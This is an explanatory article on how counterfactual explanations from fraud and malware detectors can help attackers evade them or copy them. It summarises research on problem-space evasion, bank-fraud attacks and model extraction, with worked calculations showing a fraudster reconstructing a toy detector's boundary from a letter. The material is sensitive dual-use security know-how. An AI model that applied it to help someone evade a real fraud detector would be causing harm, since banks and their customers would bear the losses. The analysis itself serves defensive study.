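A hypothetical detector flags a payment if it is large and either the payee or the device is new. The prediction "flagged" has two explanations and two counterexamples.

| | Counterexample: the payment is small | Counterexample: payee and device are both known |
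|---|---|---|
| **Explanation: large payment, new payee** | contradict each other on size | contradict each other on payee |
| **Explanation: large payment, new device** | contradict each other on size | contradict each other on device |

Every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. Otherwise, some payment could match both, and the detector would have to both flag and clear it. Anyone with all the explanations can therefore work out all the counterexamples by finding each set of feature values that contradicts every explanation and includes no unnecessary values. "Small payment" is one counterexample because it contradicts both explanations. The other combines "known payee", which contradicts the first explanation, with "known device", which contradicts the second. The same procedure derives the explanations from the counterexamples.

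An operator who published every reason for flagging a payment would therefore have published every way to pass. A single reason reveals less. A customer who hears that the bank flagged her payment because it was large and went to a new payee can infer that she has to change at least one of the two. But if her device is also new, switching to a known payee won't be enough, and she can't learn that from the reason she received.

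Ignatiev and colleagues get an adversarial example for a particular item by taking the nearest counterexample and leaving all other features unchanged. They define an adversarial example as the closest input with a different prediction, regardless of the true label, so in Freiesleben's terms it is a counterfactual. Their theorem therefore connects two kinds of explanation as much as it connects explanations with attacks.

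They illustrated the result on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, using neural networks that told 5s from 6s. In one image of a 5, they let 20 pixels vary and kept the rest fixed. If any one of the 20 was black, the answer was guaranteed to be "5", and the only counterexample was to make all 20 white. They deliberately kept the test small. The computations are hard, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so a complete list for a large detector may be infeasible.

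Later work covers explanations of a single flag, which are the kind operators usually give. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the 2019 result, which concerns the whole classifier, from a similar one about a single item. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) adds a distance limit, so a reason becomes a minimal set of features that, if held fixed, rules out any adversarial example within that distance. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) notes that if changing some set of features within the distance can alter the verdict, an adversarial example exists that changes only those features.

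Suppose the distance limit for account A is 3. If b stays at 4, no account within that limit passes. If a stays at 3, the account at (3, 1.5) passes, at a distance of 2.5. So b is the only reason for the flag and the only feature that has to change. If the bank tells the account holder only that his new devices caused the flag, he learns which feature to change, but not by how much.

### What robust training changes

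The overlap between explanations and attacks also depends on how the operator trains the detector. Adversarial training uses altered examples with their correct labels to teach a model to ignore small, meaningless changes. Altmeyer and colleagues cite earlier findings that models trained to resist attacks tend to have more meaningful counterfactuals. They attribute this to the training, which they say removes implausible ways of changing the verdict.

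During training, their own method penalises the model when finished counterfactuals differ from real examples of the target class and when it misclassifies intermediate counterfactuals. They compared the resulting networks with conventionally trained ones and measured how far counterfactuals lay from real members of the target class.

The distance fell by about 10% on the three housing and credit datasets and did not change significantly on Adult. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, improved by 25% to 63% on all four datasets. The paper's headline figure of up to 90% comes from an artificial dataset of concentric circles.

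More plausible counterfactuals can require larger changes to the input. On handwritten digits, with some pixels held fixed, the changes needed to reach another class grew by about 35%. Altmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the conventional network's weakness to adversarial attacks that make only small changes. The search for explanations had apparently been using the same weakness, and training stopped those small changes from working. The required changes also grew by 18% on one credit dataset, but they shrank by 66% on the other.

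If an altered input resembles real members of the target class, that is stronger evidence that it belongs there than the classifier's label alone, but it isn't proof. In a fraud dataset, for example, a careful thief's account may look much like an honest customer's.

The method also lets the designer mark features that people cannot change, such as age. The networks became less sensitive to those features on all but one of the nine datasets, a credit dataset. Altmeyer and colleagues did this to make recourse easier. The operator of a fraud detector might instead want to reduce sensitivity to proxies that a thief can change without giving up the fraud.

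Suppose retraining made such a shift in the invented detector, moving weight from devices to conduct, and gave the score 5a + b − 11. Account B would score −1 and pass, while account A would score 8. The closest passing account to A would be (1.46, 3.69) by straight-line distance and (1.4, 4) by the sum of the changes. Both are innocent, whereas minimizing the sum of the changes under the old detector returned an evasion. Evasion would still be possible, but the nearest fraudulent account that passes would be 3.16 away from A instead of 2.02.

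Robustness and recourse can also conflict. Altmeyer and colleagues describe a method by Ross, Lakkaraju and Bastani that trains a model so that, with high probability, people have a way to obtain the favourable verdict. It does this by deliberately making the model susceptible to adversarial changes towards that verdict, which is also the one a fraudster wants.

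## Can a counterfactual be carried out on a real program or payment?

A counterfactual for account A is a pair of numbers, such as (3, 1.5), but the account holder cannot submit those numbers to the bank. They have to do something with the real account, and the bank's software then computes new numbers from the result. Similarly, altered malware must still run and do its damage, and an altered fraudulent payment must still reach the thief. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared explanations and attacks only as lists of numbers, so the matches they found do not show that anyone could carry out the changes.

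### From numbers back to an item

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of real items the problem space and the set of possible feature lists the feature space. A function φ maps each item to its features, so a program z has features x = φ(z). Someone who starts from a counterfactual x′ must find an item z′ with φ(z′) = x′, and for software there is usually no formula that produces one. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

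The reverse step can fail in two ways. Several items may share the features x′, in which case x′ does not determine which of them to build or which would work, or there may be no item with those features. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from the detection of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. One feature records whether a page uses a certain function, so it must be 0 or 1, and no page matches a search result of 0.5. Two other features record what share of a page's links are empty and what share lead to other sites. Each can take many values, but no page has 100% empty links and 20% external ones. *CaFA* calls the first kind of limit a structure constraint and the second a relation constraint.

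Repairing an impossible answer afterwards can turn honest advice into an evasion. If the software rounds the honest answer for account A, (1.8, 2.4), to whole numbers, it returns (2, 2), which passes but is still fraudulent.

### Conditions for a working evasion

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions that an attacker's changes to a real item must meet.

- **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes. For example, he may be able to add to an item but not remove anything from it.
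- **Preserved semantics.** The changed item must still do what he needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues define this condition by a set of automated tests on which both versions must give the same results.
- **Plausibility.** The item must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically, and researchers have often asked experts to judge.
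- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive whatever the operator does to an item before the detector reads it, such as filtering noise from a recording or stripping redundant code from a program.

Meeting these conditions usually changes features that the attacker did not want to change. If he tries to change the features from x to x + δ, he gets x + δ + η, where η is the unintended change. For software, nobody can generally compute η in advance, and it can move the detector's score in either direction.

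Counterfactuals are especially sensitive to side effects because they stop at the boundary or just past it. Suppose the holder of account A aims for (3, 1), which scores −2, but his changes also register one more new device. The account ends up at (3, 2), which scores 2, and the detector flags it again. The same could happen to the holder of account B if she aims for (1, 3) but ends up at (1, 4), which scores 4. An attacker who expects side effects can leave a margin, but an honest customer who has received a letter with the smallest sufficient change has no reason to think she needs one.

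Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an evasion with a real item can exist only if the feature-space problem has a solution that respects the limits on real items. They prove that it must exist if the attacker also has a valid transformation for every permitted change of features, and each transformation produces exactly that change. Images can meet this second requirement because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but programs generally do not.

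Operators can also use counterfactual software to check whether a malicious program could be altered to evade their detector. If an exact search under the right constraints finds no counterfactual for the program, no such alteration exists. Ustun and colleagues use the same kind of proof to show that a lender's model leaves a borrower without recourse, which is a fault in a lending model but would be a strength in a malware detector. If the operator's constraints overlook a change that attackers can make, however, the search does not rule out evasion.

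The reverse step is difficult, which slows attackers down but does not stop them. Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attacker with complete knowledge of the detector on about 170,000 Android apps. The attacker needed only a few minutes on average to produce a working malicious app that passed, even against a hardened version of the detector. Attackers can also avoid the reverse step by changing real items and seeing how the verdict changes. A counterfactual then gives them a hint about which direction to try.

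### Attacks that respect the constraints

Tests of evasion on tabular data are informative only if the altered rows could be real. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, sorts the constraints on alterations into three types: which features can change, which values each may take, and how features depend on one another. It found 13 studies that address all three, five that address only the permitted values, and five that address only the dependencies. Age is the standard example of the first type, as it is in research on recourse.

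Ben-Tov and colleagues' system automatically extracts the dependencies from the data as rules called denial constraints. Each rule lists statements about a pair of records that cannot all be true together. The system then looks for a change that takes little effort and fools the classifier, and adjusts the result until it breaks none of the rules. Two members of the team, Daniel Deutch and Nave Frost, had earlier argued that counterfactual explanations improve when they respect the constraints in the data.

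Such constraints leave an attacker fewer options, but they protect a detector less than an earlier study by Sheatsley and colleagues had suggested. When Ben-Tov and colleagues ran their own attack under the kind of constraints used in that study, 87.6% of the attempts both fooled the model and satisfied the constraints, compared with at most 60% before. The attacker knew the model in both cases. Much of the apparent protection had come from a weak attack, as with the first PDF experiments of 2013. In a further test on phishing pages, examples that satisfied the denial constraints were easier to turn into real pages than examples from earlier methods.

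The newer attacks closely resemble recourse software. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tests large models for tabular data with a combination of two attacks. CAPGD is a gradient attack adapted to constraints, while MOEVA searches for a small change and adds a penalty for each constraint that the altered row breaks. Recourse software designed to give feasible advice could use the same objectives.

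*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool called AURORA and tests it on a network intrusion detector. AURORA runs five attacks, with and without constraints, and gives less weight to implausible results. A set of altered rows gets full weight if its distance from the originals is within a threshold that the tool computes from the dataset. Beyond the threshold, the weight falls linearly to one tenth at twice the threshold, then keeps falling. Rows with impossible categories get an extra penalty, but as the paper words the rule, only if they are already beyond the threshold.

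These checks test whether a row could exist, but not what its correct label would be. One of AURORA's three main measures counts how many verdicts change, and Silva and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show whether the new verdicts are correct. An account that has given up fraud therefore counts against the model in the same way as one that has evaded the detector.

### One payment and a month of history

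Fraud detectors rarely evaluate a payment by itself. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) describes systems that combine each payment with the customer's earlier ones and compute counts, totals and averages over the past hour, day, week or month. The detector uses these aggregated features as input, but the customer, or a thief who controls her account, can enter only the raw payment.

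Suppose a customer has made nine payments this month that add up to €900, and a thief sends €2,000 from her account. The detector receives an amount of €2,000, a monthly total of €2,900 and an average of €290. A counterfactual that treats these as separate features might be "with an average of €150, this payment would have passed". But ten payments with that average add up to €1,500, which is less than the new payment alone, so no such month is possible. Because the earlier payments are fixed, the amount determines the total and the average. The counterfactual would be just as useless to the customer if she had sent the €2,000 to her builder herself, because she can't change her earlier payments either.

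Carminati and colleagues give this as the reason standard attacks do not carry over to bank fraud. Their attacker could freely choose only the amount and time of a raw payment. They therefore simulated an attacker who proposes payments, computes the aggregates from the victim's history, and sends only the payments that pass his own stand-in detector. The attacker needs bank data to train the stand-in, at least a month of the victim's history, and the ability to pay from her account.

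The researchers used about a million real payments from one banking group. The data contained no known frauds, so they added artificial ones they had designed with the bank's experts. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of payments. The table gives the range over three attack plans for two of the detectors. The random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) resisted best overall, and the logistic regression was the weakest.

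| What the attacker knew | Random forest: payments that passed | Random forest: victims for whom it caught the attack | Logistic regression: payments that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the detector; had older data from the same bank | 60–63% | 68–93% | 98–100% |
| The detector's training data | 57–59% | 66–95% | 98–100% |
| How the bank computes the features | 52–65% | 66–93% | 100% |
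| Everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Knowing the training data or the list of features made little difference. An attacker who knew everything evaded detection with 100% of the payments he sent, but he dropped the planned payments that he could see would fail. These made up 61% to 69% of his planned payments against the random forest and no more than about 3% against the logistic regression. The choice of detector thus limited the losses even when the attacker knew everything about it. All of these figures depend on artificial frauds at a single bank, and Carminati and colleagues did not measure the cost of false positives.

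They also tried three standard attacks directly on the aggregated features, as if an insider could feed numbers into the bank's system. Two of the attacks fooled a neural network more than 98% of the time, but at most 16% of the same altered records got past a random forest. An outsider would also have had to find real payments that produced the altered features.

An attacker would avoid the first of these losses if the counterfactual came from the bank, because the bank computes it on the detector he wants to pass. He would still need to find a real payment that produces the counterfactual's values. If the bank's programmers build the dependencies among amounts, totals and averages into the explanation software so that honest customers get advice they can follow, they also solve this problem for the attacker.

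### The cheapest falsified transaction

Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, define the fraudster's problem in terms of what it costs him to fake features. For a transaction x, he looks for the x* that solves

minimise Cost(x, x*), subject to x* having the same true label as x and the detector misclassifying x*.

| | Counterfactual | Falsified transaction |
|---|---|---|
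| **Quantity to minimise** | distance between the two lists of features | cost of faking the features |
| **New verdict** | differs from the old verdict | differs from the true label |
| **True label** | may change | must stay the same |

Neither definition limits the size of the change, whereas Freiesleben requires adversarial examples to lie within ε of the original. Tan and colleagues omit the limit because a fraudster can change an amount or a registration date as much as his resources allow.

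When the detector has rightly flagged a fraud, both definitions require it to clear the new version. The falsified transaction is then a counterfactual with cost in place of distance and the extra condition that the fraud continues. How much this condition matters depends on the costs. Suppose the holder of account A loses 3 for each unit of a he gives up and pays 1 for each new device he removes. Both definitions give (3, 1.5), at a cost of 2.5, so an explanation that used his costs as its distance would show him how to evade the detector. If removing a device costs 8 instead, the cheapest way to pass costs 11 and leads to (0, 3.75), where he has stopped the fraud. The cheapest way to pass and continue the fraud costs 17 and leads to (2, 2.25).

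If a transaction is wrongly flagged, the detector already misclassifies it, so the optimal solution under this definition is to change nothing. That doesn't help the holder of account B, who wants the detector to stop misclassifying her. Tan and colleagues recognise in an appendix that wrongly flagged customers will also change their behaviour to get the service back, but in their model only fraudsters make strategic choices.

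Their detector, GAMER, relies less on features that are cheap to fake. It uses feature i with probability

pᵢ = min(1, Cᵢ / ΔUᵢ),

where Cᵢ is the cost of faking the feature and ΔUᵢ is what the fraudster gains from faking it when the detector uses it. The formula comes from the equilibrium of a game between the two. For example, the age of an account is fairly expensive to fake: according to market data that Tan and colleagues cite, an account about six months old cost around $42, twice the price of a new one.

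At a large online payment firm, security experts sorted 302 features into three groups and estimated that faking a feature would cost $81, $72.25 or $42.25, depending on the group, for every $100 of profit from a successful evasion. The resulting probabilities were 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65. These are consistent with dividing each cost by ΔUᵢ, which the paper's simulations estimate as the square root of the profit times the cost. For the first group, ΔUᵢ is √(100 × 81) = 90, and 81/90 is 0.9. Such costs are educated guesses, but in simulations on a public dataset, errors of up to 300% in the costs lowered GAMER's performance by only 6.5% on average.

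GAMER combines a model called Completer, which uses all the features, with a second model that leaves features out at random according to these probabilities. If the two disagree by an unusual amount, GAMER treats the transaction as falsified and uses the second model's result, unless Completer has already flagged it. Because of the randomness, the same altered payment may pass once and fail the next time, so an honest customer who follows a counterfactual explanation has only a chance of success.

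Tan and colleagues trained GAMER on the firm's transactions from October and November 2022 and tested it on those from December and January. The fraud labels came from customer complaints, which covered 200 to 300 of some 110,000 transactions a day. In January 2023, fraudsters who had found flaws in the firm's existing detector doubled the rate of losses, so the test data include real evasion, which is rare in this research.

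The paper's headline result is an average gain of 67.5% in the F1 score, which combines the share of frauds a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. This gain is measured day by day against Completer, the team's own ordinary model, although the abstract presents it as a gain over "traditional techniques of robustness enhancement". In the paper's main comparison on the firm's transactions, the gain over ordinary models was about 24%, for instance from 0.534 to 0.666 with the same type of model. GAMER scored 0.683, about 17% more than the best of four adversarial training methods, which scored 0.583. Averaging daily percentages gives great weight to days when the baseline did very badly, as Completer did in January, which may account for much of the difference between the headline result and these smaller gains.

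The paper also reports that the deployed system raised fraudsters' estimated costs by about 20%, that daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%, and that some attackers moved to other platforms. These are the firm's own figures, and there was no control group. The paper does not report how many innocent customers GAMER flagged.

### Constraints that help both readers

Research on recourse places conditions on counterfactuals because many are useless to the people who receive them. Karimi and colleagues distinguish two of these conditions. A change is *actionable* if the person can make it, and *plausible* if the result could be a real case. They imagine a doctoral student from the Middle East whom the United States refuses a visa. A successful applicant may well have the same record and a different birthplace, so the counterfactual is plausible, but the student can't change their birthplace.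 Many researchers also want explanations to be *sparse*, which means changing only a few features.

Each of these conditions has a counterpart for the attacker.

| Condition | What it does for an honest person | What it does for an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **Actionable** | she can make the change | he has a transformation that makes it |
| **Plausible** | the advice describes a realistic customer | the result does not arouse suspicion |
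| **Sparse** | she has less to understand and do | he has fewer features to fake |
| **Allows for knock-on effects** | the advice still works after she follows it | side effects do not spoil the evasion |
| **Preserves function** | her builder still gets paid | the thief still gets the money |

Karimi and colleagues note that adversarial changes can produce inputs unlike any real data. But fraud analysts look for unusual payments, so a realistic counterfactual is more useful to both the evader and the flagged user.

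The condition in the last row applies both to attackers and to a software company whose harmless program a detector has flagged, since the company also needs a version that passes and still works. The company could use the same search as a malware author, with different tests for what the program must do. A tool that helps such companies fix false positives would therefore need very little adaptation to help malware authors evade detection.

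The difficulty of making a change does more to separate the two readers. Karimi and colleagues point out that difficulty is not the same as distance, since spending money is easier than saving the same amount. Difficulty also varies between people. A customer of three years already has an old account, while a thief has to buy one or wait. An explanation that measured difficulty by what honest customers find easy and fraudsters find hard would favour the customers, but the distance measures in common use don't account for who is asking.

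The definitions separate them completely by fixing the true label, but the software cannot observe that label. The nearest practical substitute is to recommend changes only to conduct that makes an account fraudulent, never to a proxy. In the invented detector, that means changing a and leaving b alone. Account A, with four new devices, would still score 1 if its holder gave up the fraud entirely. Account B, with five, would score 5 at a = 0. The rule would keep the fraudster from learning that the detector counts his devices, but it would also leave the innocent customer with no way to pass.

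## What have attackers in experiments gained from a detector's counterfactuals?

The bank's letter to the holder of account A describes one alternative account, but he can also use it to work out how the detector treats accounts the letter does not mention. In 2021 Kuppa and Le-Khac studied what an attacker could gain from explanations of cybersecurity classifiers. Their attacker is an outsider who sees verdicts and counterfactual explanations but not the model, and who may have any of four aims.

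- **Evasion.** He uses the explanation to decide how to alter a malicious item so that it passes.
- **Model extraction.** He builds a copy of the detector from its answers, then tests his changes on the copy, where the operator can't see him.
- **Membership inference.** He works out whether a particular record was in the detector's training data. A fraud ring might learn in this way that the bank has already found one of its accounts.
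- **Poisoning.** He plants items in the data that the operator will use to retrain the detector. Counterfactuals show where the decision boundary runs, which helps him choose items that would shift it.

In an early test of this kind of attack on security data, Kuppa and Le-Khac reported that it achieved the attacker's aims. The more detailed measurements of what attackers gain from counterfactuals, beyond what a model's verdicts already give them, come from research on model extraction, which has mostly used data about income, credit and reoffending.

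Some later security research, such as *Explainable but Vulnerable* (2025), studies attacks on the explanations themselves in cybersecurity applications. An analyst may want a reliable explanation before taking down something a model has flagged, so an attacker who can distort the explanation may mislead the analyst. The fraudster behind account A, by contrast, wants the explanation to be accurate.

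### One letter about a linear detector

Suppose the fraudster knows that the detector is linear and that the letter gives the closest passing account by straight-line distance. His account is at (3, 4) and the letter gives (1.8, 2.4), so the step between them is (−1.2, −1.6). The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle. The boundary therefore passes through (1.8, 2.4) at right angles to the step, and its equation is

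1.2(a − 1.8) + 1.6(b − 2.4) = 0.

This simplifies to 1.2a + 1.6b = 6. Multiplying by 2.5 gives 3a + 4b = 15, which is the invented detector's boundary.

Account A's features, 3 and 4, match the detector's weights only by coincidence. A fraudster who got hold of the letter to the innocent holder of account B would learn as much as he would from his own. Her account is at (1, 5) and its closest passing alternative is (0.04, 3.72). The step between them is (−0.96, −1.28), or −0.32 times (3, 4), and it leads to the same line.

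The fraudster can't learn the scale of the score from the letter, because a detector with the score 6a + 8b − 30 would give the same verdicts and counterfactuals. He only wants to know which accounts pass, so he doesn't need the scale.

The fraudster can now see, for example, that (5, 0) passes with a score of 0. That account involves more fraudulent conduct than account A and no new devices. The letter had recommended (1.8, 2.4), an innocent account. An operator who sent only counterfactuals that led to honest accounts would have approved this letter, and the fraudster could still have used it to plan a larger fraud.

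### What the attacker has to know first

This reconstruction works only if the fraudster knows every feature the detector uses, the values it recorded for his account, and how the bank measures distance. If the bank minimises the sum of the changes, the letter gives (3, 1.5). A fraudster who assumed the bank had minimised straight-line distance would conclude that the detector flags accounts with b above 1.5 and ignores a. He would expect an account at (6, 1) to pass, but it scores 7.

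Rounding also misleads him. If the bank allows only whole numbers and sends (1, 3), the same calculation gives the line 2a + b = 5. He would then expect (0, 4) to pass, but it scores 1.

A safety margin does less to stop him. If the bank's software aims for a score of −1, the letter gives (1.68, 2.24), and he infers the boundary 3a + 4b = 14. This boundary is slightly stricter than the real one, so every account he expects to pass does pass.

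The attacker could remove even this error if the bank also explained favourable verdicts. Wang, Qian and Miao (2022) proved in *DualCF* that two linked counterfactuals are enough to copy a linear model exactly. The attacker gets the counterfactual for his item, then submits that counterfactual and gets its own counterfactual. The two lie equally far from the boundary on opposite sides, so their midpoint lies on it. In the invented detector, with a margin of one point each way, the two counterfactuals are (1.68, 2.24) and (1.92, 2.56), and their midpoint is (1.8, 2.4).

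The second request is for changes that would get a passing account flagged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations are uncommon but suggest that people could use them to avoid making their situation worse. A bank has little reason to give its customers these explanations.

Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, studied the more usual case, in which only people with unfavourable verdicts get counterfactuals. If the model is linear and the attacker submits n random items, the probability that he can reconstruct it is

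1 − (1 − v)ⁿ,

where v is the share of the feature space that the model rejects. The formula is the chance that at least one item draws a rejection and hence an explanation. If a detector flags 1% of the space, the chance is about 63% after 100 items and 95% after 300. Someone who already has a flagged account needs only that one. If the operator explained both kinds of verdict, a single query would always be enough.

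### Several counterfactuals together

The fraudster does not need to know the distance measure if he has several counterfactuals that lie exactly on the boundary. If the bank's software may change only one feature per counterfactual, it sends (3, 1.5) to the holder of account A and (1, 3) to the holder of account B. The only straight line through both points is 3a + 4b = 15. Two customers comparing their letters, or one fraudster with two accounts, could therefore find the rule.

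Determining a linear detector's boundary takes as many suitably spread points as there are features, so a detector with the 302 features that Tan and colleagues' security experts sorted by cost would require 302 points. But one straight-line counterfactual is enough for any number of features.

An attacker who sees only verdicts can find a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. When a = 3, the invented detector passes an account with b = 0 and flags one with b = 4. He tries b = 2, learns which half contains the boundary, and tries the middle of that half. After nine queries he has located it to within 0.01. Nine more with a = 1 give him a second point. If the operator reveals exact scores instead, he can solve for the weights and the constant with one more query than there are features.

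| What the attacker sees | Queries for 2 features | Queries for 302 features |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts, with the halving search | 18 | about 2,700 |
| Exact scores | 3 | 303 |
| Single-feature counterfactuals | 2 | 302 |
| Straight-line counterfactual | 1 | 1 |

These figures assume that the attacker can set every feature freely and that he requests counterfactuals for flagged items. For a linear detector, counterfactuals reduce the number of queries he needs, but he could achieve the same results with verdicts alone. The reduction is largest for detectors with many features and matters most where each query is expensive.

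### Copies of neural networks

A neural network's decision boundary can curve, so one counterfactual reveals only part of it. Dissanayake and Dutta proved that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual, measured by straight-line distance, meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. Each such counterfactual therefore gives the attacker a flat approximation of the boundary near that point, and the attacker needs enough of them to approximate the rest.

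For a model whose accepted region has no dents or holes, they proved that the error of this approximation shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)), where n is the number of counterfactuals and d the number of features. With 10 features, halving the error would take about 23 times as many counterfactuals. In their experiments, the error fell faster than this.

In practice, the attacker usually trains a copy of the model instead of working out its boundary geometrically. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) did this in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, which they describe as the first study of extraction from counterfactuals. Their attacker submits records to the target model, receives a verdict and a counterfactual for each, and trains a neural network on the records and counterfactuals together. They measured fidelity, the percentage of test records on which the copy and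 the target give the same verdict.

They trained target networks on three public datasets: Adult, COMPAS and Default Credit, which covers Taiwanese credit card users. For comparison, they trained copies on verdicts alone, using every record available to the attacker. The table gives the fidelity when the attacker knew the target's architecture and had records from the same source as the target's training data.

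| Data | 100 queries with counterfactuals | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | Verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 89.0% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 81.3% (8,059 queries) |
| COMPAS | 87.1% | 91.3% | 92.9% | 71.4% (1,192 queries) |
| Default Credit | 97.1% | 97.9% | 98.6% | 88.5% (4,948 queries) |

The verdict-only copies were suspiciously poor, which may exaggerate the huge advantage that counterfactuals seem to give the attacker here. On Adult, the verdict-only copy predicted people's true income group correctly 76.06% of the time, but about 76% of people in that dataset belong to the lower income group. On Default Credit, it was right 77.86% of the time, and about 78% of people did not default. A copy that gave everyone the more common verdict would score about the same, so these copies had probably learned little or nothing. On COMPAS, verdict-only fidelity rose from 71.4% to 85.0% when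 the attacker tried other architectures.

Part of the advantage probably comes from more balanced training data. Most records in Adult and Default Credit get the same verdict, but each record's counterfactual adds an example with the opposite verdict. Aïvodji and colleagues mention this as a strength of their attack. An attacker who sees only verdicts could correct some of the imbalance, for example by giving the rarer verdict more weight in training.

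The attacker's knowledge of the data also mattered. On the Adult dataset, an attacker who knew only each feature's individual distribution still reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries. One who knew nothing about the data and submitted random records reached 84% to 86%, only a few points above the weak copy trained only on verdicts. Knowing the architecture gave no clear advantage, because an attacker who didn't know it could train several kinds of network and keep the best.

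Fidelity also rose when the operator returned several counterfactuals for each record instead of one. The extra counterfactuals that give people a choice therefore also help attackers copy the model.

### Better use of the same explanations

Wang and colleagues found a flaw in this way of training the copy. A flagged record may lie far from the real detector's boundary, while its counterfactual lies just past it. A network trained to separate the two tends to put its own boundary about halfway between them. For account A and its counterfactual at (1.8, 2.4), the halfway point is (2.4, 3.2), where the real detector's score is still 5. A fraudster who trusted such a copy would submit accounts that the real detector flags.

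They solve this by training the copy on the linked pairs described above, which lie close to the boundary on both sides. They compared this method with Aïvodji and colleagues' method and with training on predictions alone. The tests used two artificial datasets, two credit datasets and one about house prices, and the results were averaged over 100 runs. The pairs gave the best copies when there were few queries. The differences between the methods shrank as the number of queries grew, because a good copy can be trained on predictions alone if there are enough of them. Each pair also requires two explanations, so how much an attacker saves depends on how the operator counts or charges for explanations.

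In another test, the attacker had five times as many records from good borrowers as from bad ones, the kind of imbalance that Wang and colleagues note occurs in fraud detection. Copies made from predictions alone became more variable from run to run, while those made with counterfactuals stayed steadier.

Dissanayake and Dutta avoid the halfway problem without asking for explanations of favourable verdicts. Their method trains the copy to put its boundary at the counterfactuals or slightly on the rejected side of them, and doesn't penalise the copy for counterfactuals it already accepts. They tested it on four datasets, with 400 queries and an attacker who did not know the target's architecture. Treating counterfactuals as ordinary examples gave 90% to 91% fidelity, and their method gave 94% to 97%. They had balanced the two most uneven datasets, so a copy that gave everyone the same verdict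 would have done much worse. But the experiment compares two ways of using counterfactuals, so it does not measure how much an attacker gains by having counterfactuals as well as verdicts.

The kind of counterfactual also affected the result. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, their method produced these copies from 200 queries:

| Counterfactual that the operator returned | Fidelity of the copy |
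|---|---|
| Closest by straight-line distance | 96% |
| Closest by the sum of the changes | 96% |
| Nearest real record with a favourable verdict | 96% |
| Changes only to features marked as changeable | 95% |
| Realistic record generated by C-CHVAE | 82% |

Most of these methods often return records well inside the accepted region, so the attacker learns less about where the boundary is. The difference was still small, except for C-CHVAE. An operator cannot rely on realism alone, because attackers learned as much from real records as from the closest counterfactuals. The real records also exposed another customer's data to the attacker.

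Models whose output changes slowly as the input changes were easier to copy. An operator who smooths a detector to make it less sensitive to small alterations might therefore also make it easier for an attacker to copy.

### Trees and forests

Banks and security companies also use decision trees, which split items by thresholds such as "more than three new devices", and ensembles of many trees. Dissanayake and Dutta acknowledge that methods that assume a smooth boundary are not well suited to these models.

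*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents an attack that uses optimal counterfactuals to copy decision trees and tree ensembles exactly, so that the copy gives the same verdict as the target on every possible input. A high-fidelity copy only has to agree with the target on most test records. The paper claims to be the first to copy such models exactly, and reports higher fidelity than earlier attacks with fewer queries. It also compares the number of queries the attack uses with the number the best possible strategy would need.

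Closest counterfactuals are informative about trees because they can reveal exact thresholds. Suppose a detector flags a payment when the amount is above €1,000 and the payee is new. If the explanation software may change only the amount, a customer who tries to send €5,000 to a new payee receives a counterfactual of €1,000. She learns the threshold from one explanation, whereas with verdicts alone she would have to try a series of amounts. An ensemble combines many such thresholds, so an attacker needs many explanations to find all those that affect the verdict.

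The paper's guarantee depends on *optimal* counterfactuals, so it does not carry over to software that returns a good but not necessarily closest alternative.

### From a copy to an evasion

Model extraction is usually a first step. Aïvodji and colleagues describe their attack as reconnaissance and a faithful copy as preparation for finding adversarial examples, but they measured only how well the copies matched the targets. Wang and colleagues, and Dissanayake and Dutta, also measured only this match. None of the three studies reports how many malicious items got past a detector through the use of a copy.

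When fraud is rare, fidelity can be a poor guide to how useful a copy is to a fraudster. The detector in the earlier calculation flagged about 6,000 accounts in a million, so a copy that never flagged anyone would agree with it on 99.4% of accounts but be useless to him. He needs a copy that is accurate on fraudulent accounts that narrowly pass the detector, and a random test set contains few of them.

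Carminati and colleagues' experiments with bank payments suggest how much a perfect copy of a detector could help an attacker. Against the logistic regression, an attacker who knew nothing about the detector already got almost all his payments through, so an explanation could help him very little. Against the random forest, complete knowledge raised the share that passed from about 60% to 100%. An exact copy of the forest could therefore be useful to him, mainly because he could use it to avoid sending payments that wouldn't get through.

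### Laboratory models and real attackers

The extraction experiments leave out many obstacles a criminal would face. The researchers trained the target networks themselves on public data, and the attacker could submit complete lists of features. A fraudster may not know which features the bank computes, and would have to find real items that match the records he wants to test.

Queries were also free in the experiments. At a bank, a fraudster might lose the account he used for a flagged query. In Tan and colleagues' market data, a new account cost about $21. If each query used up one account, the 250 queries that gave more than 90% fidelity in Aïvodji and colleagues' main tests would cost about $5,250, and the bank might retrain its detector before he had finished. A large fraud ring might pay that, but a single thief probably would not.

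On the other hand, some features of the experiments are realistic. In Aïvodji and colleagues' attack, no query depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can send all the queries at once or divide them among several identities. They point out that an operator would find it hard to tell these queries from ordinary ones. If the operator explained every flag, a ring that already loses accounts to the detector would receive explanations without doing anything more.

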